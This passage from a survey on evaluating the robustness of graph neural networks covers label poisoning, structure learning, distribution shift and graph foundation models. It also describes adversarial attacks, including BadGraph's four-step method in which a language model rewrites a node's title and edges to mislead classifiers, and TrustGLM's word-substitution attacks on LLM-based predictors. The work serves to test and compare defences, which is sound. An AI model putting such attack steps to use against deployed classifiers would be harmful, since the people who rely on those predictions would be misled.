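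Lingam and colleagues corrected these faults one at a time. Random splits weakened the attacks by up to 17 points, and tuning the GNN over only 20 configurations also weakened them. After tuning, the MG attack, which its designers had presented as the strongest, did no more damage than random label flips at budgets of 5% and 15%. But poisoning the validation labels strengthened every attack. With all the corrections in place, the LafAK attack was about 9% less effective on Cora-ML, averaged over the models. The same team had reported differences of up to 19% on that dataset in an earlier workshop paper, *Pitfalls in Evaluating GNNs Under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2023).

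GNNs can still be vulnerable to poisoned labels even after the correction. Lingam and colleagues also designed new attacks that were up to about 8% stronger than the best earlier one. On a tiny version of Cora-ML, they tried every possible change and found a single false label that lowered a GCN's average accuracy from 81% to 64%. When there are few labels, each one has a large effect on the model, which is also why the certificates against label poisoning described earlier cover so few changes.

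*Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach, 2026) uses two of the new attacks, NTK and SMulti, to compare older defences with its own method, CoLAT. The attacks use simplified models whose best weights are quick to calculate. NTK swaps labels between two classes, while SMulti can use all classes. The table gives percentage accuracy on Cora-ML with 20% of the labels falsified.

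| Training method | Clean labels | NTK attack | SMulti attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no defence | 82.7 | 53.8 | 49.3 |
| CP | 81.2 | 53.3 | 58.0 |
| CRGNN | 80.9 | 54.3 | 49.3 |
| PIGNN | 82.4 | 51.6 | 69.1 |
| RTGNN | 63.0 | 47.8 | 51.5 |
| CoLAT | 83.8 | 66.9 | 74.7 |

Of the four older methods, only CP was designed against deliberate poisoning, and none gives much protection against NTK. PIGNN, designed for random noise, gains 20 points under SMulti. RTGNN may not have been tested fairly. It trails the GCN by 20 points on clean labels here, but came within two points of the GCN on the same dataset in BeGIN, after equal tuning. However, the BeGIN result was with noisy labels.

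CoLAT trains a second network to spot nodes whose labels fit badly with their neighbours'. In each round, it gives the worst-fitting nodes whichever new label most increases the classifier's loss, then trains the classifier on the result. In one run with 28 poisoned labels, CoLAT restored ten, changed seven to another wrong class and made 13 correct labels wrong. Accuracy rose by 12% even though the number of wrong labels rose from 28 to 31, so cleaning the labels cannot fully explain the gain. Perhaps the new errors disrupt the attacker's pattern of false labels, which did its damage through the labels' combined effect.

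CoLAT's gain of 13 to 25 points on Cora-ML is large, and it had a smaller gain on ogbn-arxiv under heavy poisoning. But both attacks were computed on surrogate models without CoLAT, so these are transfer tests. An attacker who knew the defence could falsify the labels of several neighbours together, so that the false labels are consistent with one another. On Actor, a heterophilous network where neighbours' labels reveal little about a node's own label, CoLAT gave no benefit against NTK and a gain of a few points against SMulti.

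### Learning a better graph

Graph structure learning addresses faulty edges by replacing the given edges with a graph that the model learns together with its weights, as ProGNN does. *OpenGSL* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 such methods with a GCN on ten datasets, giving every method the same hyperparameter search budget on each dataset. It did not corrupt the graphs. The premise is that real graphs already contain useless edges and lack useful ones, so a better graph should improve accuracy.

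The table shows some of the results, in per cent. They are accuracies except for Questions, where they are areas under the ROC curve and 50 is chance. IDGL is another structure learner. The last column shows the best result from any structure learner, chosen by test score, which inflates it slightly.

| Dataset | GCN | ProGNN | IDGL | Best structure learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.0 | 80.3 | 84.2 | 84.6 (GRCN) |
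| PubMed | 79.0 | 79.4 | 82.8 | 82.8 (IDGL) |
| Questions | 75.8 | – | 50.0 | 74.5 (GRCN) |
| BlogCatalog | 76.1 | 73.4 | 89.7 | 95.3 (SUBLIME) |
| Flickr | 61.6 | 52.9 | 86.0 | 89.9 (WSGNN) |
| Roman-Empire | 70.4 | 56.2 | 47.1 | 65.4 (SLAPS) |

Gains of two to four points on the citation networks are several times the standard deviation over ten runs, although all ten used the same split. The gains on BlogCatalog and Flickr, two social networks, are far too large to be due to chance. On Questions and Roman-Empire, every structure learner that finished did worse than the GCN, and many others ran out of memory or took more than 24 hours.

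SLAPS scored 91.7% on BlogCatalog and 83.9% on Flickr, even though it ignores the original edges and builds its graph from node features alone. The original edges in these networks evidently mislead a GCN, and most of the large gains come from not relying on them. This benefits users, but an MLP might provide much of the same improvement, so a comparison with only a GCN overstates what learning a new graph contributes. Zhou and colleagues also found no significant correlation between a method's accuracy and the homophily of its learned graph, although several of the methods aim for homophily.

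Structure learners are also often promoted for staying accurate as edges become worse, which none of these figures measures. GSLB, another benchmark of such methods from 2023, includes robustness tests. A slower decline than a GCN's would be good evidence if edges were added and deleted at random, but if Metattack chose the changes with a GCN as the surrogate, the test would again favour any method that replaces the graph. The adaptive attacks on ProGNN are a more demanding test than either, and few other structure learners have been tested with adaptive attacks.

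### Distribution shift

Distribution shift comes in two main kinds. If $x$ is an input graph and $y$ its label, their joint distribution is

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x).$$

In covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes between training and testing while $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same, as when a model is tested on new kinds of molecule that obey the same chemistry. In concept shift, $p(y\mid x)$ changes, so the same input features predict a different label. The baseline for specialised methods is ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average loss on the training data without accounting for shift.

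The GOOD benchmark provides separate splits for the two kinds of shift. Each graph in its synthetic dataset GOOD-Motif joins a base, such as a wheel or a ladder, to a small motif, such as a house or a cycle, and only the motif determines the class. In a simplified version with two motifs and two bases, 90% of the houses might sit on wheels and 90% of the cycles on ladders. A model that uses only the base is then right 90% of the time in training. If the link between base and motif disappears in the test data, that model is right half the time, while a model that uses the motif is always right.

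Some specialised methods beat ERM by a wide margin on GOOD-Motif. Many of them search for a part of the graph that determines the label, and GOOD-Motif is built so that such a part always exists, which may not be true of real molecules. In GOOD-HIV, the task is to predict whether a molecule inhibits HIV, and the scaffold split puts molecules with different core structures into the training and test sets. On this split, published scores for specialised methods are mostly within a few points of ERM's, which is about how much ERM's own scores vary between runs. Averaging many runs reduces the error, so a gain of that size can still be real. But repeating the experiment with new random seeds on one scaffold split cannot show that the gain would carry over to a different set of scaffolds.

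The choice of validation data matters more here than in any other test in this section. Most specialised methods have a setting that trades accuracy on familiar data for stability under shift. Tuning it on validation data from the training distribution tends to favour a low value. Tuning it on data from a third distribution, which GOOD also supplies, can favour a higher value, but it gives the developer information about the coming shift that a user may not have. Choosing the value by test score would bring back the selection bias described earlier. Whichever rule an author adopts, ERM needs the same validation data and an equally long search, including over the GNN it trains.

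BeGIN compared methods for noisy labels under equal tuning, and OpenGSL did the same for structure learning. Some gains survived, namely CLNode's on product networks and those from replacing misleading edges on BlogCatalog and Flickr. The small leads over ERM on real molecules can't be counted among them until they also survive equal tuning on several scaffold splits.

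## Are pretrained and language-model-based graph models more robust?

The models covered so far mostly learn from a single dataset. Newer ones train on other data first, which might make them less dependent on any one graph and harder to mislead. A graph foundation model is pretrained on many graphs so that it can work on a new graph with little or no further training.

Different graphs have different features and classes, which makes such models hard to build. Many developers avoid part of the problem by using text-attributed graphs, in which every node has a text, such as a paper's abstract or a product description. A language model can turn any text into a fixed-length vector, so all the graphs get the same kind of features.

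Language models can either supply the node features for a GNN that makes predictions on these graphs, or make the predictions themselves from a node's text and some information about its neighbours.

### Foundation models against tuned GNNs

Platonov, Bazhenov and colleagues (2026), in *A Fair Evaluation of Graph Foundation Models for Node Property Prediction*, compared nine foundation models with eight GNN variants on ten clean datasets from GraphLand, a benchmark built from industrial applications. They ran 100 rounds of hyperparameter search for each GNN on each dataset, and tried ten learning rates for the foundation models that allow fine-tuning (further training).

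The table covers the four classification datasets. For hm-categories it reports accuracy in per cent, and for the other three it reports average precision, a measure suited to rare classes.

| Model | hm-categories | tolokers-2 | city-reviews | artnet-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best tuned GNN | 73.5 | 58.9 | 78.5 | 49.4 |
| Best of six other foundation models | 20.1 | 40.4 | 66.1 | 20.4 |
| TAG, no fine-tuning | 58.7 | 59.5 | 78.9 | 50.2 |
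| G2T-FM, fine-tuned | 65.6 | 59.8 | 80.7 | 50.4 |
| GraphPFN, no fine-tuning | 55.3 | 61.3 | 80.3 | 51.8 |
| GraphPFN, fine-tuned | 78.7 | 62.8 | 80.9 | 53.5 |

Six of the nine foundation models performed worse than every GNN on all four datasets. The other three, TAG, G2T-FM and GraphPFN, are prior-data fitted networks, which are transformers trained on many synthetic datasets until they can take a whole new dataset as input, including the known labels, and predict the missing labels in one pass. The fine-tuned GraphPFN ranked first on all ten datasets.

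Platonov and colleagues also helped design GraphPFN, G2T-FM and GraphLand, so confirmation from another group would be valuable. TAG comes from a different team, but where it beats the best GNN, it does so by less than one point. The winning models are also slow at prediction. On city-reviews, a GNN took at most 1.2 seconds, while GraphPFN took a minute and a half and TAG more than half an hour.

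High accuracy on clean data does not show how these three models respond to corrupted data. Their design may make poisoning easier. Without fine-tuning, the labelled nodes are part of the input, so an attacker does not have to simulate a training run to falsify them.

### Random noise and shifted data

*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) introduced GRL-Safety, which tests twelve methods on 25 text-attributed graphs. It covers corrupted inputs, distribution shift, class imbalance, fairness between groups of nodes, and whether explanations identify the edges that matter. Five of the methods are foundation models, and none of those five were among the nine in the previous comparison.

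To test robustness to corruption, Guo and colleagues trained each model on the clean graph, then either added random noise to the features or deleted random edges. The table shows the harshest settings, where the noise had twice each feature's standard deviation or half the edges were deleted. The figures are averages over the Citeseer, DBLP, PubMed and WikiCS datasets.

| Model | Accuracy with feature noise (%) | Drop in points | Accuracy with edge deletion (%) | Drop in points |
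|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 74.0 | 1.3 | 73.7 | 1.5 |
| GIT | 64.5 | 9.5 | 71.1 | 3.0 |
| UniGraph2 | 65.5 | 5.2 | 68.9 | 1.4 |
| OFA | 57.9 | 12.0 | 64.0 | 5.9 |

GAT, a plain GNN from 2018, ends up ahead of these three foundation models in both tests. Its small losses are not very surprising, because independent noise partly cancels when a GNN combines neighbours (an average over nine nodes has a third of the noise of a single node), and random deletion leaves the mix of classes among a node's neighbours about the same on average. DeepWalk and Node2vec, which use only edges, lost almost ten points when half the edges were deleted. GRL-Safety has no MLP baseline, so it can't show whether the models that lost little still gained anything from the edges.

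The degree-shift test trained models on the 60% of nodes with the most edges and tested them on the 20% with the fewest. GraphMAE, which pretrains by reconstructing hidden features but is not a foundation model, had the smallest average drop over six datasets, at 6.75 points. On WikiCS, it classified 76.5% of the low-degree nodes correctly, compared with 76.2% for GraphSAGE and 73.8% for GIT, the best foundation model on that dataset. On PubMed, the foundation model GFT led with 88.8%, just ahead of GraphSAGE at 88.2%.

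Foundation models did better under scaffold shift on two molecular datasets, BACE and Tox21. The figures are areas under the ROC curve.

| Model | BACE, random split | BACE, scaffold split | Tox21, random split | Tox21, scaffold split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 66.7 | 56.9 | 80.9 | 74.9 |
| UniGraph2 | 68.5 | 56.7 | 75.5 | 70.2 |
| GIT | 82.8 | 65.2 | 83.0 | 76.0 |
| OFA | 84.0 | 66.6 | 81.8 | 75.5 |

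Guo and colleagues rank the models by how much their scores drop, which puts GraphSAGE first on BACE and UniGraph2 first on Tox21. But GraphSAGE drops less on BACE mainly because its score starts so low. OFA scores almost ten points higher than GraphSAGE on the scaffold split, so it would be the better choice for classifying new kinds of molecule. Some of that lead may come from weak baselines, since the GNNs had two layers and fixed hyperparameters.

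No type of model performed best in all five areas. GRL-Safety also excludes adaptive attacks, so its results are evidence only about noise and shift.

### Language models as a source of features

*Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (March 2026) tested models in which a language model supplies the features. It paired eight feature-producing methods with three GNNs (GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE), giving 24 models, and compared them with the same GNNs using simple features such as word counts. Six attacks, including Nettack and Metattack, altered edges, and three altered text by misspelling words, replacing words or rewriting sentences.

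The enhanced models were more accurate than the baseline under almost every attack. E5-Large, a text-embedding model, and TAPE generally produced the strongest features. In TAPE, GPT-3.5 writes explanations and a smaller language model encodes them together with the original text. The table compares TAPE with the baseline, both using a GCN, before and after Metattack changed 20% of the edges. Tape-arxiv23 contains computer science papers from 2023 or later.

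| Dataset | Baseline, clean (%) | TAPE, clean (%) | TAPE's lead | Baseline, attacked (%) | TAPE, attacked (%) | TAPE's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0 | 81.7 | 0.7 | 74.6 | 78.0 | 3.4 |
| PubMed | 86.2 | 93.1 | 6.9 | 74.1 | 84.9 | 10.8 |
| ogbn-products | 66.0 | 85.9 | 19.9 | 63.8 | 84.3 | 20.5 |
| Tape-arxiv23 | 57.7 | 74.5 | 16.8 | 51.0 | 71.3 | 20.3 |

On the last three datasets, TAPE already had most of its lead on the clean graph, and the attack widened it by only 0.6 to 3.9 points. Most of NRGNN's lead on DBLP was also present before the attack. Some enhanced models were hardly more robust than the baseline. With features from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, a GCN lost 31.9% of its accuracy on Cora's target nodes under Nettack, compared with 32.0% for the baseline.

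The remaining gain may come mostly from relying less on edges. GraphSAGE, which keeps a node's own features separate from its neighbours', still scored 94.1% on PubMed with TAPE's features after the same attack. TAPE's features also separate the classes well on their own, as 92% of a PubMed node's nearest neighbours in feature space share its class. An MLP on these features might beat the GCN's 84.9% under attack, but the comparison doesn't include one.

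Text attacks did much less damage. After the sentence-level attack, the strongest of the three, a GCN with SimTeG features lost 0.2% of its accuracy on Tape-arxiv23, while the baseline lost 7.9%. But on PubMed, a GCN with E5-Large features lost 4.7% and the baseline lost 0.8%. Combining this attack with Metattack on PubMed cut E5-Large's lead over the baseline from 10.6 points to 3.7.

### Attacks on the text of the node itself

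Two other studies found language-model-based systems far more vulnerable to changes in text. *TrustGLM* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested three systems that use a language model to make the prediction. The text attacks replace a few words with similar ones and query the system repeatedly to find a version that changes its answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent under the stronger of two such attacks.

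| Dataset | GraphPrompter, clean | GraphPrompter, attacked | LLaGA, clean | LLaGA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 67.7 | 41.5 | 87.8 | 46.7 |
| PubMed | 94.4 | 72.2 | 89.0 | 62.8 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 72.7 | 49.9 | 73.2 | 53.2 |

Edge attacks and shuffling the list of possible classes in the prompt also caused significant losses. An ordinary GNN isn't vulnerable to the shuffling because it doesn't take such a list as input. Training on attacked examples showed promise as a defence.

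Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?*, presented BadGraph, an attack that changes text and edges together at test time. The attacker doesn't know the model under attack and trains a separate GNN to find nodes very unlike the target. A language model then does the following:

1. It deletes the target's edge to its most relevant neighbour.
2. It adds an edge to one of the unlike nodes.
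3. It takes a keyword from that node's text that indicates its class.
4. It rewrites the target's title to include the keyword and fit the other class, while keeping some of the original words.

BadGraph changes only two edges per target and costs about a tenth of a cent. The table shows percentage accuracy on Cora. SBERT is a language model that turns sentences into vectors, and DeepSeek-V3 is a large language model that makes the prediction itself.

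| Model | Clean | Text only | Edges only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, word-based features | 85.5 | 84.2 | 78.7 | 71.3 |
| GCN, SBERT features | 87.1 | 80.2 | 78.1 | 56.0 |
| GCN, TAPE features | 89.7 | 85.9 | 80.9 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.9 | 25.6 | 67.0 | 17.0 |

Under the full attack, a GCN is much less accurate with SBERT features than with simple word-based features, and slightly less accurate with TAPE features. Under older edge attacks, the SBERT and TAPE features would have appeared more robust than the word-based ones. On ogbn-products, none of the older attacks that Chen and colleagues tried lowered the accuracy of a GCN with TAPE features by more than half a point, whereas BadGraph lowered it by almost 14 points.

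These results are compatible with the poisoning study because the attackers alter different nodes. In the poisoning study, the text attacks altered only the training nodes, which made up 10% of each graph. The test nodes kept their original text, and the GNN could learn from many unaltered texts around the altered ones. In TrustGLM and BadGraph, the attacker edits the text of the node that the model must classify.

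The effect of an attack also depends on the type of model. A GNN combines a node's altered text with the texts of its neighbours, which dilutes the change. DeepSeek-V3 relies mostly on the node's own text, so BadGraph lowered the model's score on Cora by 46 points when it changed only text and by five when it changed only edges. A language model that makes the prediction can therefore be robust to false edges and still be vulnerable to altered text.

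BadGraph's figures probably overstate this weakness. If an attack rewrites a paper's title to fit another topic and links the paper to that topic, the new class may be correct. Chen and colleagues argue that the attack is stealthy because the graph's overall homophily barely changes, but this doesn't show that the target's true class stayed the same. TrustGLM's word replacements are meant to preserve meaning, so the changed predictions are better evidence of real errors. They still don't show that language models are more fragile than GNNs, because the text-attack results cover only systems in which a language model makes the prediction.

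### Old faults in the new studies

The poisoning study used only attackers who didn't know the model. It applied the same altered graphs to the baseline and enhanced models, so its favourable results show resistance only to transfer attacks. The study also proposes deleting edges between nodes with dissimilar language-model features as a defence, which raised a TAPE-based GCN from 84.9% to 94.2% on PubMed after Metattack. However, Jaccard-GCN and GNNGuard also filter edges by similarity, and both did badly against attackers who accounted for the filter.

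TrustGLM's edge attacks are also transfer attacks, computed on a surrogate such as a GCN. Its text attacks are a harder test because they adapt to the tested system's answers. BadGraph is a transfer attack that succeeded, which is enough to prove fragility if the attack left the true classes unchanged. Song and colleagues found that a GNN pretrained on clean graphs can fail badly after prompt tuning on a poisoned one. Their main adaptive experiment also amounted to a transfer test.

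Unequal features are a problem mainly in the poisoning study, where the baseline's features contain much less information about the text. GRL-Safety avoids this by giving the same SBERT features to every method that uses features. BadGraph's experiments also allow a fair comparison because they test each GNN with several kinds of features.

Pretraining adds a new form of leakage. A language model's training data may include the papers in Cora or PubMed, perhaps along with their topics. The pretraining graphs in GRL-Safety include PubMed and WikiCS, two of the four datasets in its corruption test. This exposure should help the foundation models, yet GIT, UniGraph2 and OFA trailed GAT by 4 to 15 points on these two datasets under feature noise. Leakage is a bigger concern for OFA's best result, the smallest drop when models trained on arXiv papers up to 2010 were tested on papers from 2017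 onward. The pretraining data also included the arXiv graph, so OFA may already have been trained on the later papers.

*Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* describes two checks for leakage. The first was to include Tape-arxiv23, a dataset of papers newer than GPT-3.5's training data. The enhanced models were still more accurate than the baseline on this dataset, but the baseline's relative loss of accuracy under attack compared better with theirs than it had on the older datasets. This is what one would expect if leakage had helped the enhanced models on the older datasets.

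For the second check, the researchers fine-tuned E5-Large on data that included test set examples, varying their share from 0% to 100%, and then attacked the edges. More overlap raised accuracy but hardly changed the share of accuracy lost under attack, and the advantage over the baseline remained even with no overlap. This is fairly good evidence that leaked labels do not explain the smaller relative losses, at least for E5-Large. The first check is less conclusive for newer models, because two of the other language models tested, ModernBERT and Linq-Embed-Mistral, came out in 2024 and may have been pretrained on papers from 2023.

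## What should a robustness benchmark require?

Tests of newer models repeat old faults partly because each research group still sets its own rules. Five proposals would replace these with common ones. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (GRB, 2021) supplies datasets, attacks and public leaderboards. Mujkanovic and colleagues released a "unit test" with their re-evaluation of seven defences. It is a collection of attacked graphs for testing new defences. Ngo and colleagues set four criteria for evaluating attacks. *GraphBench* (December 2025) offers fixed splits and tuning tools for graph learning in general. Kurashkin, Tynchenko and colleagues (2026) propose a checklist for authors and reviewers in *Evaluation Rigor from Graph Neural Networks to Graph Foundation Models*. The table shows how much each proposal covers.

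| Requirement | GRB | Unit test | Four criteria | GraphBench | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Black-box evasion | Edge changes before or after training | Grey-box attacks on single nodes | No attacks | Not covered |
| Several splits | No | Yes | Yes | No | Asks for seeds and spread |
| Equal tuning | No | Not covered | Yes | Tools supplied, partly used | Yes |
| Baseline without edges | No | Yes | No | On some datasets | Yes |
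| Attacks built for the defence under test | No | No | No | No attacks | Not covered |

### The Graph Robustness Benchmark

GRB grew out of a 2020 contest in which attackers added nodes to a large academic graph. In that contest the test nodes were available during training, so a defender could memorise the genuine nodes and recognise the injected ones. GRB instead tests models on nodes that were not available during training. Its attacker knows the graph and the training labels and may query the model a limited number of times, but doesn't know which model or defence is in use. In one scenario the attacker changes existing edges, and in the other it adds new nodes with a limited number of edges and range of feature values.

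GRB's five datasets range from a cleaned version of Cora with 2,680 nodes to AMiner, a citation network with 659,574. GRB sorts each dataset's nodes by degree, drops the top and bottom 5%, and divides the rest into thirds. It draws a test set from each third and labels the three sets easy, medium or hard to attack.

These levels show differences that an average hides. On AMiner, the injection attack TDGIA lowered a plain GAT's accuracy from 59.9% to 42.4% on easy nodes, but only from 75.8% to 75.0% on hard ones. But the GAT was already 16 points less accurate on easy nodes before the attack, about half of the 33-point gap afterwards. Both groups also faced the same number of injected nodes, and an absolute budget like this favours nodes with many edges.

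To rank defences, GRB sorts a model's accuracies from lowest to highest, $s_1\le s_2\le\dots\le s_n$, and computes

$$\text{score}=\sum_{i=1}^n w_i s_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{1/i^2}{\sum_{j=1}^n 1/j^2}.$$

On easy nodes, the GAT's accuracy is 59.9% without an attack and 42.4%, 57.4%, 57.5%, 58.5% and 58.5% under five attacks. The lowest accuracy gets a weight of 0.67 and the highest 0.02, which gives a score of 47.5%, compared with a plain average of 55.7%. The weighting brings the score closer to the worst case, but an attacker who could choose among the five would use TDGIA, which lowers accuracy to 42.4%. Adding a useless attack to the leaderboard would also raise the score, because it would take weight from the effective ones. The envelope curve of lowest accuracies avoids both problems.

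GRB's main weakness is that it computes its gradient-based attacks on a GCN and transfers them to the other models, as Mujkanovic and colleagues point out. The top defence on AMiner, an adversarially trained GAT, scored 67.9% on the full test set without an attack and 67.7% after TDGIA injected up to 1,500 nodes. Because this defence lost only 0.2 points, the benchmark can hardly show that a newer one resists these attacks better.

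The error bars on GRB's leaderboard are also too narrow for comparing defences. GRB repeats each attack ten times on the same trained model, so the error bars include variation in the attack but not variation across data splits or training runs. Each model has one fixed configuration per dataset, and most models share the same learning rate and dropout rate.

### The unit test and the four criteria

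The unit test rules out weak defences with little effort. If one of the attacked graphs removes a defence's advantage, the defence is not robust in the worst case, and nobody has to design a new attack to prove it. Graphs altered to fool ProGNN were particularly good at fooling other models. Passing the test proves much less, as SVD-GCN showed. The collection also covers only edge changes on two small citation networks, and designers can tune their defences against it because it is public.

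Ngo and colleagues concentrate on how researchers run a test. Their criteria are:

- The attacked model has gone through model selection, as it would in practice.
- Results are averages over several random splits, with standard deviations, and the splits are public.
- The target nodes have diverse structural roles.
- The tests include both ordinary and defended models.

In their own experiments, they used five splits, three runs per split and 50 correctly classified targets per run: ten each with the highest degrees, lowest degrees, highest margins and lowest margins, and ten chosen at random. They also added a naive attack, L1D-RND, which chooses edges using only node degrees and features. It was the strongest attack in 19 of 45 evasion tests on defended models, so the more elaborate attacks were a weak test of the defenses in those 19 cases.

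The criteria do not require attacks designed to get around a defence, which the team deliberately left out. They also allow transductive evasion tests, and the team's own evasion tests are transductive.

### GraphBench and the reporting checklist

*GraphBench* has 38 datasets from areas such as chip design, weather forecasting and social networks. It contains no attacks, but it tests models under distribution shift. One task is to predict how much engagement users' future posts will receive on the social network Bluesky. Models train on an earlier period and are scored on a later one, when the graph has more users and edges. In another group of tasks, models learn to imitate classic graph algorithms and are then tested on larger graphs than those in training.

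Two of the baselines on Bluesky, an MLP and DeepSets, ignore edges, though DeepSets also pools the features of all the nodes. On the network of users who quote each other, the mean absolute error was 0.810 for DeepSets, 0.784 for the MLP, 0.768 for a simple GNN and 0.737 for an improved GIN. The edges therefore help, reducing the error by 0.016 to 0.047 compared with the MLP. But the data were divided into periods in only one way, so we can't tell how much these errors would vary from one period to the next.

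The tuning tool saves computing time by training many configurations for 1,000 steps and continuing only the most promising to 100,000. The GraphBench team ran 60 trials for each baseline on its datasets of logic problems, but lacked the computing resources to do so on the other datasets. If a later paper uses the tool on its own model and copies the published baseline scores for those other datasets, the tuning will again be unequal, which the tool was meant to prevent.

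The checklist from Kurashkin and colleagues rests on a review of 150 studies, 51 of which they read in full depth. It has four axes:

- Statistical rigour covers random seeds, the spread of results and significance tests.
- Baseline fairness means tuning simple baselines, including ones that ignore the graph, with the same budget as the new method.
- Data integrity covers leakage, duplicates and contamination.
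- Claim integrity asks whether a gain survives fair tuning and a benchmark that can tell methods apart.

They attribute the failures on all four axes to saturation, meaning that benchmarks no longer separate good methods from bad ones. GRB's AMiner leaderboard is saturated in this way. But a leaked split or an untuned baseline would mislead readers on a new benchmark too, so saturation is probably only part of the explanation. The axes also leave out the attacker, so a paper could satisfy all four and still test its defence only with attacks computed on a GCN.

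### A protocol

The strengths of these proposals can be combined with the lessons of the re-evaluations. For a new defence, the order of work would be:

1. State the threat model before running any attack, including the budget and whether the attack comes before or after training. Otherwise an author can choose the most flattering setting afterwards. Evasion tests need unseen test nodes, so that a model cannot pass by remembering the clean graph, and local budgets should be relative to each node's degree.
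2. Check the datasets for duplicates, leaked labels and tiny classes. The versions of Squirrel and Chameleon that Ngo and colleagues used have 5,201 and 2,277 nodes, the same sizes as before Platonov and colleagues removed the duplicate pages.
3. Draw several splits, publish the lists of nodes, and run every model on all of them. Some splits are harder than others, and sharing them stops that from favouring one model.
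4. Give every model the same number of tuning trials, including the surrogate used for transfer attacks. Ngo and colleagues found that tuning a GIN changed its misclassification rate under one poisoning attack by about 15% on average.
5. Include a tuned GCN and a tuned MLP. On Chameleon, GNNGuard deleted every edge, so no attack on the edges could change its predictions and it had a perfect score. An MLP would have had the same score, which shows that the result says nothing about using a graph safely. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also recommend a baseline whose edges come only from the similarity of node features, to test whether the real edges add anything.
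6. Run simple attacks, such as random edge changes and L1D-RND. If a complicated attack does no more damage than these, it is a poor test of the defence.
7. Run transfer attacks, including the unit test, and then adaptive ones. A defence that fails the cheap tests doesn't need the expensive ones. The adaptive attacks should include both gradient-based and search-based methods, and a certificate can supply a lower bound where one is available.
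8. Plot the lowest accuracy found at each budget, with the MLP's accuracy as a flat line. A defence may lead at one budget and trail at another, and the line shows when the graph stops being useful.
9. Report clean accuracy beside robust accuracy, with paired differences from the GCN. If a defence is four points ahead both before and after an attack, it is a better classifier but has not lost any less accuracy.
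10. Release the code, splits, chosen hyperparameters, trained models and attacked graphs. Others can then check the reported accuracy without repeating the search for an attack, and can start from these graphs when they look for a stronger one.

### Is a gain of two points real?

The ninth step needs some statistics. Suppose a defence and a GCN face the same attack on five splits, with these invented accuracies in per cent:

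| Split | GCN | Defence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 62 | +4 |
| 2 | 64 | 65 | +1 |
| 3 | 61 | 60 | −1 |
| 4 | 55 | 58 | +3 |
| 5 | 62 | 65 | +3 |
| Mean | 60.0 | 62.0 | +2.0 |

The gains have a standard deviation of 2.0, so the standard error of their mean is $2.0/\sqrt5=0.89$. With five values, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side:

$$2.0\pm2.78\times0.89\approx(-0.5,\ 4.5).$$

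The defence wins on four of the five splits, but the data are compatible with no gain. Without pairing, the interval would be about twice as wide, from −2.8 to 6.8, because it would also reflect differences in difficulty between splits.

Even the narrower interval is too optimistic, because the calculation treats the five gains as independent. All the splits come from one graph, so a node in one split's test set is often in another's training or test set. Nadeau and Bengio observed in *Inference for the Generalization Error* that most significance tests in machine learning ignore the variability due to the choice of training set.

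Suppose the gains on any two splits have a correlation of $\rho$. The gains then resemble each other more than independent ones would, so their spread understates the true variance by a factor of $1-\rho$. Averaging $J$ splits also removes less of the error. Together, the two effects change the factor $1/J$ in the variance of the mean to

$$\frac1J+\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

The correlation is hard to estimate. A common correction sets it to the test set's share of the training and test data combined, which gives a standard error of

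$$s\sqrt{\frac1J+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the gains. With 60% of the nodes for training and 20% for testing, the standard error in the example rises from 0.89 to 1.46 and the interval widens to between −2.1 and 6.1. More splits would help only up to a point. If the standard deviation stayed at 2.0, the margin would never fall below about 2.3 points, however many times one redrew the splits. Narrowing it further takes more data.

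The correction is less reliable for the common split into 10% training, 10% validation and 80% test nodes. With this split, $n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$ is 8 and the margin grows to 16 points. That margin is probably too wide, since small training sets drawn at random hardly overlap, but the uncorrected margin of 2.5 points is probably too narrow. Neither interval measures how well the defence would work on a different graph.

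Some recent papers report results this way. *TAN* (2026), which classifies graphs built from tissue images, uses the corrected test on a dataset with 15 overlapping splits. It also adjusts for making five comparisons, since a method is more likely to win at least one by luck when there are several. On a second dataset, which has only one split, it reports averages over random seeds and no significance tests.

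Real gains can vary even more than those in the invented example. *Operational Feature Fingerprints of Graph Datasets via a White-Box Signal-Subspace Probe* (2026) compares a new classifier with the strongest baseline on ten shared splits of six clean datasets. On Texas, the mean gain was 2.0 points, as in the example, but gains on individual splits ranged from −10.2 to +8.5. On Amazon Computers, the mean gain was 1.9 points, with a range of −1.0 to +7.6.

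The mean gain was positive on all six datasets, and a t-test on the six means gave $p=0.01$. This is some evidence that the classifier tends to help, but the test treats the datasets as independent, and three of them are tiny networks of web pages. The test also doesn't show whether the classifier will help on any particular graph.

### Worst-case or practical attackers?

None of the five proposals in the table requires attacks built for the defence under test. Ngo and colleagues leave them out because, in practice, neither attackers nor defenders know the other side's model or strategy. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* gives a similar reason, that operators usually deploy their models in secret. Ngo and colleagues also found that PR-BCD did only slightly more damage when they ran it directly on a defended model than when they transferred it from a surrogate.

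Mujkanovic and colleagues prefer worst-case attackers, since a model that withstands them should withstand weaker ones too. GRB itself cites Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that security should not depend on the method staying secret. The PR-BCD result is weak evidence against preferring worst-case attackers, because running a general attack directly on a defence is much less demanding than designing an attack around it, as the attack on SVD-GCN showed.

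Which defence performs best can depend on the attack. GNNGuard was the best defence on homophilous graphs in the tests by Ngo and colleagues, but it did little better than a GCN under adaptive attacks. A benchmark should therefore report results under both adaptive and non-adaptive attacks.

### One ranking or separate scores?

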